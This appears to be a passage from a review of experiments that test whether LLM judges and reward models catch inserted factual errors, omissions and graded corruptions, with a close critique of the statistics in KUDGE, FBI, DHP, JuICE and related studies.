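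These calculations assume that the 54 answers are independent, which may not be true. All 31 models responded to the same 90 instructions, so some of the answers may respond to the same instruction. One annotator also wrote all the errors, and another might have chosen less obvious dates or made cleaner reversals.

The overall rate of 17% mostly reflects word-level errors, which make up 63% of the set. If each level counted equally, the average would be 30% for GPT-4o and 36% for Claude. Estimating the rate at each level to within about ten percentage points would require more than 90 errors per level.

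### What changed along with the size

As in the canal example, larger edits gave the judges more chances to notice an error. The printed part of the garden passage contains four swapped labels, while the date example has one changed digit. If GPT-4o had an independent 3% chance of noticing each small change, it would notice at least one of four changes 11% of the time, far below its 57% on paragraphs. But the interval for word-level errors extends to 15%, and at that rate it would notice at least one of four 48% of the time. With so few answers, we can't rule out that the number of changes explains most of the difference.

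The errors differ in kind as well as length. The researchers define word-level edits as subtle changes to single words, and paragraph-level edits as changes to an argument or comparison. A judge might be better at noticing reversals than wrong names or numbers, whatever their length. *ReFACT* (2025), a test of whether models can find errors in scientific answers, offers some evidence for this. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.69 and 0.61 on two measures of locating negated statements, but only 0.13 and 0.24 on locating swapped entities such as names and terms, though both kinds of error can be a word or two long.

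The errors also differ in importance. An answer comparing Korean and French gardens is wrong if it swaps the two, but an answer about how colonial rule affected the Korean language is still useful if one date is wrong. A judge writing a short review has good reason to mention only the swap, even if it noticed both errors.

An experimenter could isolate the effect of an error's size by expressing the same false claim in a word, a sentence and a paragraph, and inserting each version into a separate copy of the same answer. The experimenter could vary the number of errors separately, as Gharsallah and colleagues later did by altering more and more facts in each answer.

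Son and colleagues suggest that judges may be able to assess the logic or coherence of an answer but are less suited to checking whether it is true. The results don't separate these abilities, because all 54 errors were factual, including the paragraph-level ones that the judges caught most often. The suggestion would be right if the judges caught those because the edits left contradictions behind, as in the garden passage, but wrong if they caught them by knowing what French gardens look like. Testing this would require one set of paragraph-level errors with no internal contradictions, and another with contradictions that judges could notice without outside knowledge.

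The researchers also conclude that the models may be poor fact-checkers in unfamiliar languages and cultures. But the corruption experiment has no English version, so it can't show that Korean made the errors harder to detect; the models may overlook a wrong year just as often in English.

### What a miss means under the grading prompt

The prompt for grading single answers, printed in the appendix, contains the instruction, the answer, a reference answer that deserves a score of 5, and a scoring rubric. The judge has to write feedback "strictly based on the given score rubric, not evaluating in general", followed by a score from 1 to 5. The fixed part of the prompt includes no request for a list of factual errors.

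Questions with the same subject and type of reasoning share a rubric, so a rubric can't include facts specific to one answer. The rubrics and their accompanying criteria cover the answer's effectiveness, its cultural accuracy, and how well it uses features of Korean such as honorifics. A judge could count a wrong date for the colonial period against cultural accuracy, but it could also read that criterion as covering only customs and values. In that case, it would be following the prompt correctly if it left the date out of its feedback.

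A miss therefore has several possible explanations:

- the judge didn't know the correct fact;
- it knew the fact but didn't connect it with the statement in the answer;
- it noticed the error and took it for a typing mistake;
- it noticed the error but thought that the rubric excluded it.

Only the first two explanations are failures of detection. The distinction may not matter to someone using the judge to filter training data, since the false statement gets through either way, but it affects which fixes could work. A better prompt could help if the last explanation is right, but it can't supply a fact that the judge lacks. An experimenter could narrow down the causes by asking the judge afterwards whether the altered statement is true.

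GPT-4 searched the web and drafted the reference answers, which two of the researchers then reviewed and corrected. A judge that misses an error when the reference contains the true fact has clearly failed to compare two texts, but when the reference lacks that fact, the miss may only show a gap in the judge's knowledge.

This difference may account for part of the size effect. A reference answer to the garden question has to describe both kinds of garden, so it would expose the swap. A reference answer about colonial rule and the Korean language could easily leave out the year that rule began. If that pattern is common, the judges could find the relevant facts in the reference for most paragraph-level errors but had to rely on memory for many word-level ones. Sorting the 54 errors by whether the reference contains the true fact would show how much this mattered.

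A reference answer can also lead a judge to overlook whether a response is true. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of Korean legal question answering, the LLM judge agreed with human evaluators 88% of the time. Many of its mistakes came from treating the official answer as an absolute standard. When that answer was short, the judge tended to mark down responses for more specific details, even though the human evaluators accepted them. Such a judge might lower the score of an answer with a false date only because the reference gives no date, and a study that relied on scores would count this as detecting the error. Son and colleagues avoided that mistake by reading the feedback.

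However, they don't report how many false criticisms appeared in the feedback on the uncorrupted answers, so it is unclear how often the judges objected to true statements. This doesn't undermine the nine successes, because a judge is unlikely to name the exact inserted error by accident.

### The original and the corrupted copy side by side

Son and colleagues then showed the judges each original answer alongside its corrupted copy and asked which was better. They also ran two reward models on the pairs. Each row below gives an evaluator's accuracy on the 818 ordinary pairs in KUDGE, then its results on the 54 corrupted pairs.

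| Evaluator | Ordinary pairs | Chose the original | 95% interval | Named the real error | Invented a reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.11% | 37 (68.52%) | 55–79% | 32 | 16 |
| GPT-4o | 87.76% | 36 (66.67%) | 53–78% | 26 | 13 |
| OffsetBias-RM-8B | 89.11% | 23 (42.59%) | 30–56% | – | – |
| FsfairX-RM-8B | 90.22% | 21 (38.89%) | 27–52% | – | – |

GPT-4o named 26 errors here, compared with nine when it graded the answers alone, and Claude's count rose from nine to 32. These increases are very unlikely to be luck. Even if GPT-4o had failed here on all nine answers where it succeeded before, 35 fair coin flips would give a split at least as uneven as 26 to 9 only about 0.6% of the time.

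In one printed verdict, GPT-4o compares two answers about the novelist Choi In-hun and the short-story writer Kim Seung-ok. It notes that the corrupted answer swaps who wrote their best-known works, and labels this a crucial error. In another, Claude chooses the original answer, which blames South Korea's heavy spending on private tutoring on an education system built around entrance exams. The corrupted answer blames an education system focused on basic science and Nobel Prizes.

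Son and colleagues suggest that comparing answers in pairs may make evaluation more accurate. This is plausible, because differences are easier to notice when two texts are nearly identical. But the instructions also changed. The pairwise prompt has no rubric, and it lists accuracy among the qualities to consider, along with helpfulness, relevance, depth, creativity and level of detail. If a judge had noticed a wrong date but not reported it because of the rubric, it could now do so. We can't tell from the experiment how much of the improvement came from the second text and how much from the new instructions.

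The order of the answers may also have affected the accuracy figures, although the prompt includes an instruction to ignore it. Son and colleagues don't report showing each pair in both orders, and the original answer comes first in both printed verdicts. If it always came first, a preference for the first answer would have raised a judge's accuracy, and a preference for the second would have lowered it.

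Claude's results suggest that something other than the error influenced its choices. It chose the original in 37 pairs and named the real error in 32. If it chose the original every time it named the error, it chose the original in only five of the other 22 pairs. Random choice would give five or fewer less than 1% of the time. When Claude missed the error, it may have preferred the corrupted copy because of its position or wording. Or it may sometimes have named the error and chosen the corrupted copy anyway. For GPT-4o, the same calculation gives 10 of 28, which is within the range expected by chance.

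Invented reasons appeared in 30% of Claude's verdicts and 24% of GPT-4o's, which is a problem for anyone who relies on a judge's explanations. The prompt required a choice between A and B and did not allow ties. A judge that detected no difference still had to explain a preference, which may have encouraged it to make up a reason. Allowing ties would show how many of these reasons came from the forced choice.

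### Did the reward models prefer the errors?

The reward models scored below 50%, as Son and colleagues point out, but not by enough to show that the models preferred false statements. If FsfairX had guessed at random on every pair, its number of correct choices would have been at least this far from the expected 27, in either direction, about 13% of the time. For OffsetBias, the figure is 34%. Pooling the two results wouldn't help much, because OffsetBias was partly built from FsfairX and the two are likely to make some of the same mistakes. If the true accuracy were 39%, an experimenter would need about 160 pairs for an 80% chance of showing that it was below 50%.

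The reward models did far better on the ordinary pairs, but those pairs were easier. Each pair contained an answer that people had scored above three and an answer from a different model that they had scored two or lower. A reward model could get most of these right by recognising fluent, complete answers, which doesn't help when both answers are equally fluent and complete.

The gap between the judges and the reward models is better supported than the claim about chance. The smallest gap between a judge and a reward model is between GPT-4o, with 36 correct choices, and OffsetBias, with 23. If the two sets of choices were independent, a gap this large would arise by luck about 2% of the time. McNemar's test would be more appropriate, but it requires the verdicts on each pair, and the paper gives only totals. Later researchers tested reward models on larger sets of pairs that differ by one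 error.

In another experiment in the same paper, FsfairX scored reliably below chance. The researchers had GPT-4o write 32 solutions to each of a set of difficult science questions, then paired a correct solution with an incorrect one for each question. FsfairX chose the correct solution in 17% of 99 Korean pairs and 19% of 99 English pairs. Random guessing would almost never produce such low scores. Son and colleagues think that the reward models did badly because they were small. Limited ability would explain a score near 50%, but a score of 17% means that something about the incorrect solutions led the model to score them higher. The results on the 54 pairs with inserted errors can be explained without such a preference.

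### Evidence from newer judges

Newer models have replaced GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but nobody appears to have published a rerun of the 54 answers with newer judges. The closest later test that includes Korean is *JuICE* (2026), which covers errors that language models made without being told to in 1,050 long answers. The answers concern life in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh, and 150 are in Korean. Native speakers and two language models searched the answers for cultural and linguistic errors, and the researchers kept only the errors that the human validators agreed on.

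The judge in this test has to mark the passage that contains each error. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, finding 55% of the errors, but 54% of the passages it marked matched no confirmed error. Claude Opus 4.7 found 36%. The six best judges found between 38% and 69% of the objectively false statements about a culture, the category closest to the errors in KUDGE. These figures may overstate how well the Gemini and GPT judges did, because earlier models from those families helped find the errors. No judge caught more than 48% of the errors that people had found.

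The newer judges all caught false statements at higher rates than the 17% that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached on single answers in 2024, but better models are only one possible reason. *JuICE* tells the judge to examine every paragraph for errors, while the KUDGE prompt asked it to assess the answer under a rubric. Its errors also have a different origin and cover three more countries. Measuring progress since 2024 would require giving the same 54 answers to a current judge, once with the original prompt and once with a prompt that asks for factual errors.

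## Checklists that test one kind of error at a time

The larger errors in the Korean answers differed from the smaller ones in kind as well as size, so that experiment can't show which kinds of error judges overlook. An experimenter can find this out with a checklist, by defining the kinds of error in advance, putting only one kind into each answer, and counting the misses for each kind separately.

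The best-known checklist for LLM judges is FBI, which Doddapaneni and colleagues released in 2024. They started from 500 prompts and produced 2,400 altered answers. Of these, 516 are harmless edits. The other 1,884 contain an error from one of 22 categories, grouped under four abilities:

| Ability | Corrupted answers | Examples of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 483 | A wrong name or number, a negated fact, a missing fact |
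| Long-form writing | 528 | Misspellings, events out of order, vague passages |
| Instruction following | 379 | The wrong format, less than the prompt asked for |
| Reasoning | 494 | A wrong sum, formula or unit |

GPT-4 Turbo inserted the errors, which students checked, and was also the main judge. With a simple prompt that asked for an explanation and a score, it gave the corrupted answer the same score as the original for 25% of the reasoning errors, 54% of the factual errors, and 57% of the errors in each of the other two groups. A judge can find a wrong sum by redoing it, but can spot a changed fact only if its training covered that fact. The rates also varied widely within each group. In long-form writing, the judge missed 10% of the incoherent passages but 80% of the misspellings. When the working was correct and only the final result was wrong, it missed 44% of the errors, about twice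 its rate for wrong sums.

### Three definitions of a miss

The share of factual errors that GPT-4 Turbo missed ranged from 11% to 76%, depending on the format and the prompt:

| Format and prompt | What counts as a miss | Factual errors missed | Harmless edits with no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, simple prompt | Same score as the original | 54% | 71% |
| One answer, axis and rubric | Same score as the original | 76% | 97% |
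| Two answers, axis and rules | Original not chosen in both orders | 42% | 72% |
| One answer, original as reference | Full marks for the corrupted answer | 11% | 63% |

An axis is an instruction to judge a single quality. For factual questions, that quality was hallucination, meaning invented content. A rubric describes what each score means, and the rules serve the same purpose when an evaluator compares two answers.

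The definition of a miss must differ between formats because their outputs differ. When a judge scores the original and the corrupted copy separately, the experimenter can compare the two scores. In a pairwise test, the judge only chooses between them. In the reference-guided test, the original serves as the reference, so the judge scores only the corrupted copy, and the experimenter checks whether it still gets full marks. The percentages of misses from the three formats are therefore not on the same scale.

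The pairwise definition is the strictest. A judge that guessed between the two answers would pick the original in both orders only a quarter of the time, so it would miss 75% of the errors. GPT-4 Turbo missed 42%. Among the 476 factual pairs with a usable result, it chose the original in both orders for 278 and the corrupted copy in both orders for only two. It called 68 pairs equal, and its verdict on the other 128 changed with the order of the answers.

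The reference-guided definition of success is the most lenient, since taking off a single point is enough. GPT-4 Turbo gave nine out of ten to 108 of the 483 answers with factual errors. If a nine counted as a miss, the miss rate would rise from 11% to 33%. The reference probably did help, but the size of the improvement depends on which scores count as misses.

Even the two single-answer results are hard to compare. Doddapaneni and colleagues note that GPT-4 Turbo did better with simple prompts than with detailed ones. But the simple prompt also produced a different verdict on 29% of the harmless edits, compared with 3% for the axis and rubric prompt. Subtracting these rates from the detection rates leaves 17 percentage points for the simple prompt (46 minus 29) and 21 for the axis and rubric prompt (24 minus 3), which is too small a difference to call either better. The rubric prompts also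 used a coarse scale of 1 to 3, and widening it to 1 to 5 slightly reduced misses.

### Errors that judges named but did not penalise

FBI's judges sometimes named an error without lowering the score. To count these cases, the researchers had GPT-3.5 Turbo check the judges' explanations for any mention of a mistake when the score had not changed.

With the simple prompt, this added 21 factual errors to the 220 that had lowered the score. With the axis prompt, it added 111 to the 127 that had. The totals are almost the same, 241 and 238 out of 483, although the axis prompt had looked much worse on scores alone. This suggests that the axis affected whether the judge lowered the score for an error more than whether it detected the error.

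The totals are probably too high because GPT-3.5 Turbo checked for any reported mistake, not specifically the inserted one, so a judge that criticised a true statement would have counted as a success. Even so, about half of the factual errors were reflected in neither the score nor the explanation.

The same thing happens with newer judges. In the 2026 study of agents that work with health records, Ghafouri reviewed 40 verdicts in which a judge had called a faulty record safe. In nine, the judge's explanation mentioned that a value the agent reported contradicted the health record. A developer who trains a model on the verdicts alone would reward the model for the fault.

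### A strict judge that looked like the best one

Doddapaneni and colleagues read some of Llama 3 70B's verdicts and found that it rarely gave full marks to anything. This made it seem by far the best judge when the judges had the original as a reference. It gave full marks to just 1% of the answers with factual errors, compared with 11% for GPT-4 Turbo, but it also gave them to only 13% of the answers with harmless edits, which deserved full marks.

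The harmless edits are not divided by ability, so the fairest comparison is with all the corrupted answers. The percentages in the middle columns below come from the published score counts and the results on harmless edits:

| Judge | Corrupted answers that lost marks | Harmless edits that lost marks | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 97% | 87% | 10 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 87% | 67% | 20 |
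| GPT-4 Turbo | 79% | 37% | 42 |
| Prometheus 2 | 56% | 62% | −6 |

Llama fell from first place to third. Prometheus 2, a model trained specifically to grade answers, took marks off for harmless edits slightly more often than for real errors. GPT-4 Turbo missed more errors than Llama did, but its deductions were much better evidence of a real error.

The harmless edits may make all four judges look a little worse than they were, because many of those edits are complete paraphrases, while the errors are small changes.

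### When one error lowers every score

Many judges give separate scores for qualities such as fluency, coherence and factual accuracy. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether an error in one quality lowers only the score for that quality. If it lowers other scores too, the scores don't reliably show which kind of error a judge has noticed.

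One study used GPT-4 to edit 1,000 texts, including summaries and paraphrases, in 18 ways each. Each edit was meant to damage one quality and leave unrelated ones alone. Forty people judged a sample to confirm which scores each edit should affect. In one example, a summary says that Josh wants to buy a tablet and that Brian recommends other brands over Apple. In an edited version, Brian calls Apple the best brand. The new sentence is false but grammatical, so the grammar score should stay the same.

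It did not. The table gives the average drop in GPT-3.5's scores, on a five-point scale, for four of the edits:

| Edit | Grammaticality | Non-contradiction | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 3.65 | 1.22 | 0.61 |
| Facts that conflict with the source | 2.78 | 3.68 | 2.52 |
| Added details the source doesn't support | 0.41 | 1.18 | 0.23 |
| A deleted sentence | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

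Conflicting facts lowered the grammar score almost as much as the non-contradiction score. Misspellings also lowered the score for agreement with the source by more than a point. A drop in a judge's "accuracy" score is therefore weak evidence that the judge found a factual error, especially if the editor also introduced a typo by accident.

GPT-4 lowered the intended scores more reliably than GPT-3.5 but was worse at leaving unrelated scores unchanged. Hu and colleagues tried longer definitions and told the judges to rely solely on the stated criterion, which brought only slight and unstable improvements. The pattern persisted even when they left the criterion blank. They conclude that the models have a default way of grading that the prompt only partly overrides.

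This confusion matters less for an experimenter who asks for one overall score, since a false statement should lower that score anyway. It is a serious problem for anyone who uses separate scores to identify specific errors.

### Polish, padding and newer judges

The judges in these two studies are long out of date. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, tested seven later ones, released in 2024 and 2025, on 2,092 pairs of answers to questions in medicine, law, science and other fields. GPT-4o wrote a flawed counterpart to each correct answer, using one of four kinds of error:

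- an invented fact, such as a made-up statistic;
- a reversed logical relationship, such as swapping cause and effect;
- an overclaim, which turns a qualified statement into an absolute one;
- an omitted condition, such as a missing warning about who should not take a drug.

Each kind appears in 523 pairs. The researchers then made two more versions of every pair. The polished version has a more formal and authoritative tone. In the padded version, the flawed answer is about twice as long but contains the same error. The judge had to choose one answer and could not declare a tie.

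The first four columns of figures show accuracy on the plain pairs, where guessing would score 50%. The last two show the share of pairs that the judge got right in both the plain and altered versions.

| Judge | Invented fact | Reversed logic | Overclaim | Omitted condition | Plain and polished | Plain and padded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 99% | 99% | 86% | 94% | 93% |
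| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94% | 97% | 99% | 93% | 93% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% | 99% | 99% | 94% | 96% | 85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92% | 98% | 96% | 92% | 93% | 82% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 93% | 97% | 95% | 95% | 64% |
| GPT-4o | 80% | 95% | 97% | 94% | 90% | 62% |
| GPT-4o mini | 67% | 88% | 94% | 95% | 83% | 51% |

Of the 245 plain pairs on which at least one judge chose wrongly, 152 contained an invented fact and only 16 contained reversed logic. This fits the results in FBI, where judges were better at catching errors they could find by reasoning than errors that required outside knowledge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the exception. It rarely missed an invented fact but did worse than every other judge on omissions.

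Polish rarely hid the errors, changing the verdict in 2% to 9% of pairs, depending on the judge. Padding changed about a third of the verdicts from GPT-4o and Llama and 41% of those from GPT-4o mini, but only 6% of those from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The weaker judges apparently treated length as a sign of quality. The published results for polish and padding combine the four kinds of error, so they don't show whether padding hid omissions better than it hid invented facts.

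The high scores on plain pairs partly reflect who wrote the errors. Li and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write new flawed answers for 200 of the questions, using the same instructions. An automatic check rated the new errors as about equally subtle, but every judge did worse on them. Accuracy on invented facts fell by 22 to 40 percentage points, and even Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 22 points on errors it had written. The judges' ranking on invented facts did not change. A checklist can therefore rank judges quite reliably but is a poor guide to how many errors they would miss elsewhere.

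The researchers also built 139 harder pairs. In each pair, Gemini 2.5 Pro added a small flaw to the correct answer and one or two true statements to the flawed answer. Accuracy on omissions dropped to between 33% and 57%, but only 30 pairs tested omissions, so most of these results are compatible with guessing. The right choice is also less clear in these pairs. An answer that lacks one condition but has two more useful facts might reasonably be preferred to a complete answer with a new flaw, and a judge that chose it may have noticed the omission but given it less weight.

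### Altered facts and omitted facts

Deleting the sentence about locks from the canal passage would leave three true statements, so a judge checking them would find nothing wrong. To notice the omission, the judge has to think of something the text doesn't mention and decide that it belongs there.

Researchers have studied omissions much less than false statements. Reiter (2026), in *dont ignore omissions*, found about five times as many papers on hallucination as on omission in an early 2024 copy of the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language technology. He also describes a study of 100 real medical cases. Language models gave potentially seriously harmful responses in 23% of them, and 76% of those responses were harmful because of an omission.

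One of FBI's six factual categories consists of answers from which GPT-4 Turbo removed an important fact. As a judge, GPT-4 Turbo missed these more often than any other factual error in all four set-ups:

| Format and prompt | Altered or added facts missed, by category | Removed facts missed |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, simple prompt | 46–59% | 64% |
| One answer, axis and rubric | 69–80% | 99% |
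| Two answers, axis and rules | 27–40% | 87% |
| One answer, original as reference | 0–9% | 52% |

The prompt partly explains the 99%. The judge's task was to look for invented content, and removing a fact doesn't add any. The reference-guided result is harder to explain, because the reference contained the missing fact. In that test, 36 of the 53 factual errors that received full marks were removed facts. Without them, the miss rate would have been 4% instead of 11%.

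*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), which Ghafouri cites, shows how large the gap can be. The study tested judges of clinical notes that AI systems draft from recordings of consultations. The judge reads the transcript and the note and decides whether the note is sound. In three earlier audits of such notes, omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors.

The researchers built 500 pairs, each with a clean note and a copy containing one error. In 298 pairs the copy lacks a fact from the transcript, and in the other 202 it contains an added or altered fact. Removing a fact completely was difficult because nearly a third of the facts appeared in more than one place. Of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, a panel of models confirmed only 71 as successful.

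Fox and colleagues tried eight versions of a judge, all using the same GPT model. The versions differed in whether the judge checked only for unsupported statements or also for missing information, whether it gave a yes-or-no answer or a score, and whether it ran once or eight times. For each version, they calculated how often the flawed note scored lower than its clean version, counting a tie as half. They call this paired discrimination, but it differs from the measure defined earlier because here 0.5 means chance.

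The eight versions scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added and altered facts, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. The versions instructed to look for missing information did only slightly better than the others. One of them flagged 42% of the notes with an omission, but it also flagged 32% of the clean ones. Two versions run on a Gemini model showed the same gap, scoring 0.95 and 0.96 on added or altered facts and 0.55 and 0.68 on omissions.

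A short note can leave things out for good reason, so some of these misses may be sound judgement. The researchers acknowledge that their standard is stricter than doctors need. But the best version scored only 0.68 even on omissions they had classed as critical, such as a missing allergy. It scored lowest, at 0.53, when the deleted fact still appeared elsewhere in the note, though these omissions also matter least to a careful reader.

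The judges in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* caught 86 to 95% of omissions, but they had an easier task because they saw the complete answer next to the incomplete one and had to choose between them. FBI's pairwise judge also saw both answers, but it could call them equal, and it did so for about half of the removed facts. The newer judges probably benefited from both the comparison and the forced choice, neither of which is available when checking a single clinical note.

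In Ghafouri's study, the hardest error for judges to spot was a reported value that contradicted the health record, even when they had the record. Omissions are therefore not always the hardest errors, though the judges were generally better at spotting a wrong patient, dose or unit than a missing step.

Fox and colleagues think that judges miss omissions because there is no text to point to, and they tested a way around this. One language model call lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note, and another checks whether each fact is in the note. On 131 omissions set aside for testing, this method scored 0.79, while the best ordinary judge scored 0.53 to 0.65. The researchers had built the test by listing facts in much the same way, which could have favoured the method, but a simpler fact-by-fact checker with its own prompts did equally well.

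The judges also did poorly at first partly because all eight versions had to answer without a separate reasoning step, to keep costs down. With a reasoning budget, a judge using a single prompt that told it to list the facts and then check them flagged 37% of the notes with omissions and 6% of the clean ones. This was better than the ordinary judges, but it still missed nearly two-thirds of the incomplete notes.

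## Experiments that vary the size, number and position of errors

A checklist shows which kinds of error a judge overlooks, but not whether its scores keep falling as an answer gets worse. This matters to anyone who ranks answers by score, since an answer with five errors should rank below the same answer with one. Gabriel and colleagues had already argued that a usable summary metric must give lower scores as a summary gets worse. Later researchers tested LLM judges in a similar way, by damaging a text more and more heavily or by moving one error to different places.

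### Edits to characters, words and sentences

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *DHP Benchmark*, damaged good texts at three levels. They took 100 texts from each of six datasets, which covered summaries, story endings, answers to questions and translations. Most edits came in a minor and a major version. These are some of the edits to news summaries, which were about 340 characters long on average:

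| Level | Edit | Minor | Major |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character | Delete random letters and digits | 10 | 50 |
| Word | Replace names, places or numbers with fictional ones | One | More than one |
| Sentence | Shuffle sentences | Two | All |

Twelve language models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B, scored the originals and the damaged copies separately. For each kind of edit, the researchers compared the two sets of scores with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. This test ranks the changes in score by size and checks whether the drops outweigh the rises. It gives a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the edit made no difference. Wang and colleagues then converted the p-value into a "discernment score":

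D = log(p) / log(0.05)

A D of 1 corresponds to a p-value of 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance, and a D of 2 to a p-value of 0.0025.

On most datasets, most models had an average D above 1, and GPT-4 Turbo did best overall. But on summaries of scientific articles, every model except GPT-4 Turbo had a D below 1 for at least one kind of edit.

These results don't show whether larger edits were easier to notice, because Wang and colleagues report only the average and the lowest D across all levels. Results for each level would still be hard to interpret, since the edits also differ in kind. For answers to questions, the character-level edits were typos and deletions, while the sentence-level edit swapped in an answer to a different question. Comparing 10 deleted letters with 50 would be a better test of size. The Korean experiment gives results by level, but its levels also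 differ in both size and kind.

A judge can also get a high D while missing most of the errors. Suppose it lowers its score for 10 of 100 damaged texts but misses the errors in the other 90 and leaves their scores unchanged. The Wilcoxon test excludes unchanged scores, and ten drops with no rises give a p-value of about 0.001, so D is 2.3.

When a task had several criteria, such as fluency and coherence, the researchers combined the p-values using a harmonic mean, which depends mostly on the smallest values. But the printed formula omits the multiplication by the number of criteria, so four nonsignificant p-values of 0.2 would combine to 0.05 and reach the significance threshold.

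A second version of D avoids this problem by weighting the criteria. Ten experts voted on which criterion each edit should affect most, and their votes set the weights. On translations, Llama 3 8B's lowest D was much worse under this version, falling below 1. The model had lowered its scores for the damaged texts, but on the wrong criteria, much as GPT-3.5 did in the study by Hu and colleagues.

### Five versions of one answer

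Gharsallah and colleagues, at the French research institute EURECOM, varied the number of false facts instead. They presented their experiment at a workshop in 2025, in *Peut-on faire confiance aux juges ?*, and an extended version from September 2026 has the same results. Their pipeline turns a correct answer into five versions, A0 to A4:

1. A language model paraphrases the correct answer. This is A0, which should still be entirely true.
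2. A parser, a program that analyses grammar, marks phrases that are likely to contain facts, such as dates, numbers and the objects of verbs. It skips the subjects of sentences, because changing who did something could alter the answer too drastically.
3. The program drops any phrase that shares a word with the question, ignoring common words such as "the".
4. A language model ranks the remaining phrases by importance, and the program keeps a set share of them, such as the top 80%.
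5. The program sorts these phrases into four groups, each with a mix of more and less important ones.
6. A language model replaces one group at a time with plausible but wrong alternatives, such as a different gas or country. Each version keeps the earlier changes, so A4 contains all four groups.

In the Independence Day example, the question is who the United States won its independence from. The main changes are:

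| Version | New errors |
|---|---|
| A1 | The adoption of the Declaration moves from July 4 to August 5, 1776. |
| A2 | The year becomes 1781, and the vote for independence comes "several days" before the adoption instead of two. |
| A3 | The federal holiday becomes an unofficial event, the adoption becomes a proposal, and the vote moves from July 2 to August 2. |
| A4 | The country becomes the "United States of the Colonies", and British rule becomes Spanish rule. |

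The number of false facts rises steadily, but the answer doesn't get worse in every respect. In A1, the date of the vote conflicts with the date of the adoption. A3 removes this contradiction by moving the vote to August 2, so a judge that looks for inconsistencies could find fewer in A3 than in A1.

A judge could also reasonably give A1, A2 and A3 similar scores, because all three correctly imply that the colonies broke away from Britain. Only A4 gets this wrong. In another printed example, about who wrote the text for "Jeanie with the Light Brown Hair", A1 already names the wrong songwriter. In a third, about who breaks a tie in the US Senate, even A4 correctly names the Vice President. The researchers acknowledge that the damage varies across questions and that some changes leave the main point intact.

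### The comparison with an expert's errors

To check the pipeline, Gharsallah and colleagues had a human expert write the same five versions for 20 questions. Two evaluators then compared the expert's version with the pipeline's, without knowing which was which, and chose the one that better fitted the intended level of error. They could also accept or reject both. The researchers counted 85% of the 100 pairs as ties. When they excluded A0, where there was little to disagree about, 82.5% of the remaining 80 pairs were ties.

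These figures make the two sources look more alike than the individual verdicts do, because a pair could count as a tie when only one evaluator was undecided. Both evaluators accepted both versions in just 32 of the 80 pairs. In another 34, one evaluator accepted both versions and the other preferred one, choosing the pipeline's in 21 cases and the expert's in 13.

The two evaluators gave the same verdict on 51% of the pairs, compared with 45% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.113. The comparison supports the claim that the pipeline's errors were no worse than the expert's, but the evaluators agreed too little to show that either set of versions matched the intended levels. The evaluators also had no specific instructions for edits that left the main point unchanged.

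### What a rank correlation measures

The researchers used Kendall's tau to check whether scores fell in the right order from A0 to A4. Five versions form ten pairs. For each pair, one looks at whether the version with more errors has a higher or a lower score. If no two scores are equal, the formula is

tau = (rises − falls) / 10

A perfect evaluator gets −1, because all ten pairs fall. When some scores are equal, a common correction replaces the 10 with √(10 × u), where u is the number of pairs with different scores. Here are four invented evaluators:

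| What the evaluator does | A0 | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers the score at every step | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | −1.00 |
| Misses the errors in A1 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | −0.95 |
| Gives the three worst versions the same score | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | −0.84 |
| Puts A2 and A3 in the wrong order | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | −0.80 |

The evaluator that misses the errors in A1 gets a better tau than the one that gives three versions the same score, even though the second evaluator scores A1 lower than A0. Tau is therefore a poor substitute for a detection rate. It also ignores the size of each drop, so scores of 0.90, 0.89, 0.88, 0.87 and 0.86 would give a perfect tau of −1.

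Pearson correlation, the study's other measure, does take size into account. It is closest to −1 when the scores fall by equal amounts from one version to the next.

### Counting claims and judging whole answers

Gharsallah and colleagues made five versions of 100 answers to questions that people had typed into Google. Six language models, given the correct answer as a reference, scored the versions from 1 to 5. The researchers compared these judges with "factual correctness", a metric from the evaluation toolkit RAGAS.

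RAGAS uses a language model to split the answer and the reference into short claims, then checks each set against the other. Precision (P) is the share of the answer's claims that the reference supports, and recall (R) is the share of the reference's claims that the answer contains. The final score is F1 = 2PR / (P + R). If RAGAS splits the canal passage into five claims and one has a wrong date, P, R and F1 are all 0.8.

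The researchers also tried a variant that uses less compute, in which a language model splits the text and a small specialised model checks whether one claim follows from another.

| Method | Language model | Kendall's tau | Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | Prometheus 2 7B | −0.70 | −0.62 |
| LLM judge | Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.72 | −0.63 |
| LLM judge | Mistral Small 3.1 24B | −0.76 | −0.71 |
| LLM judge | Gemma 3 4B | −0.79 | −0.63 |
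| LLM judge | Phi-4 14B | −0.81 | −0.74 |
| LLM judge | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.86 | −0.74 |
| RAGAS | GPT-4o mini | −0.95 | −0.87 |
| Cheaper variant | Gemma 3 12B | −0.96 | −0.82 |
| Cheaper variant | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.94 | −0.83 |

Scores based on counting claims tracked the inserted errors more closely than judgements of the whole answer. The fairest comparison is between the two rows for Llama 3.3 70B, because RAGAS ran on GPT-4o mini, which the researchers did not test as a judge. Llama's tau was −0.86 when it judged the whole answer, and improved to −0.94 when it split the text into claims and the specialised model checked them.

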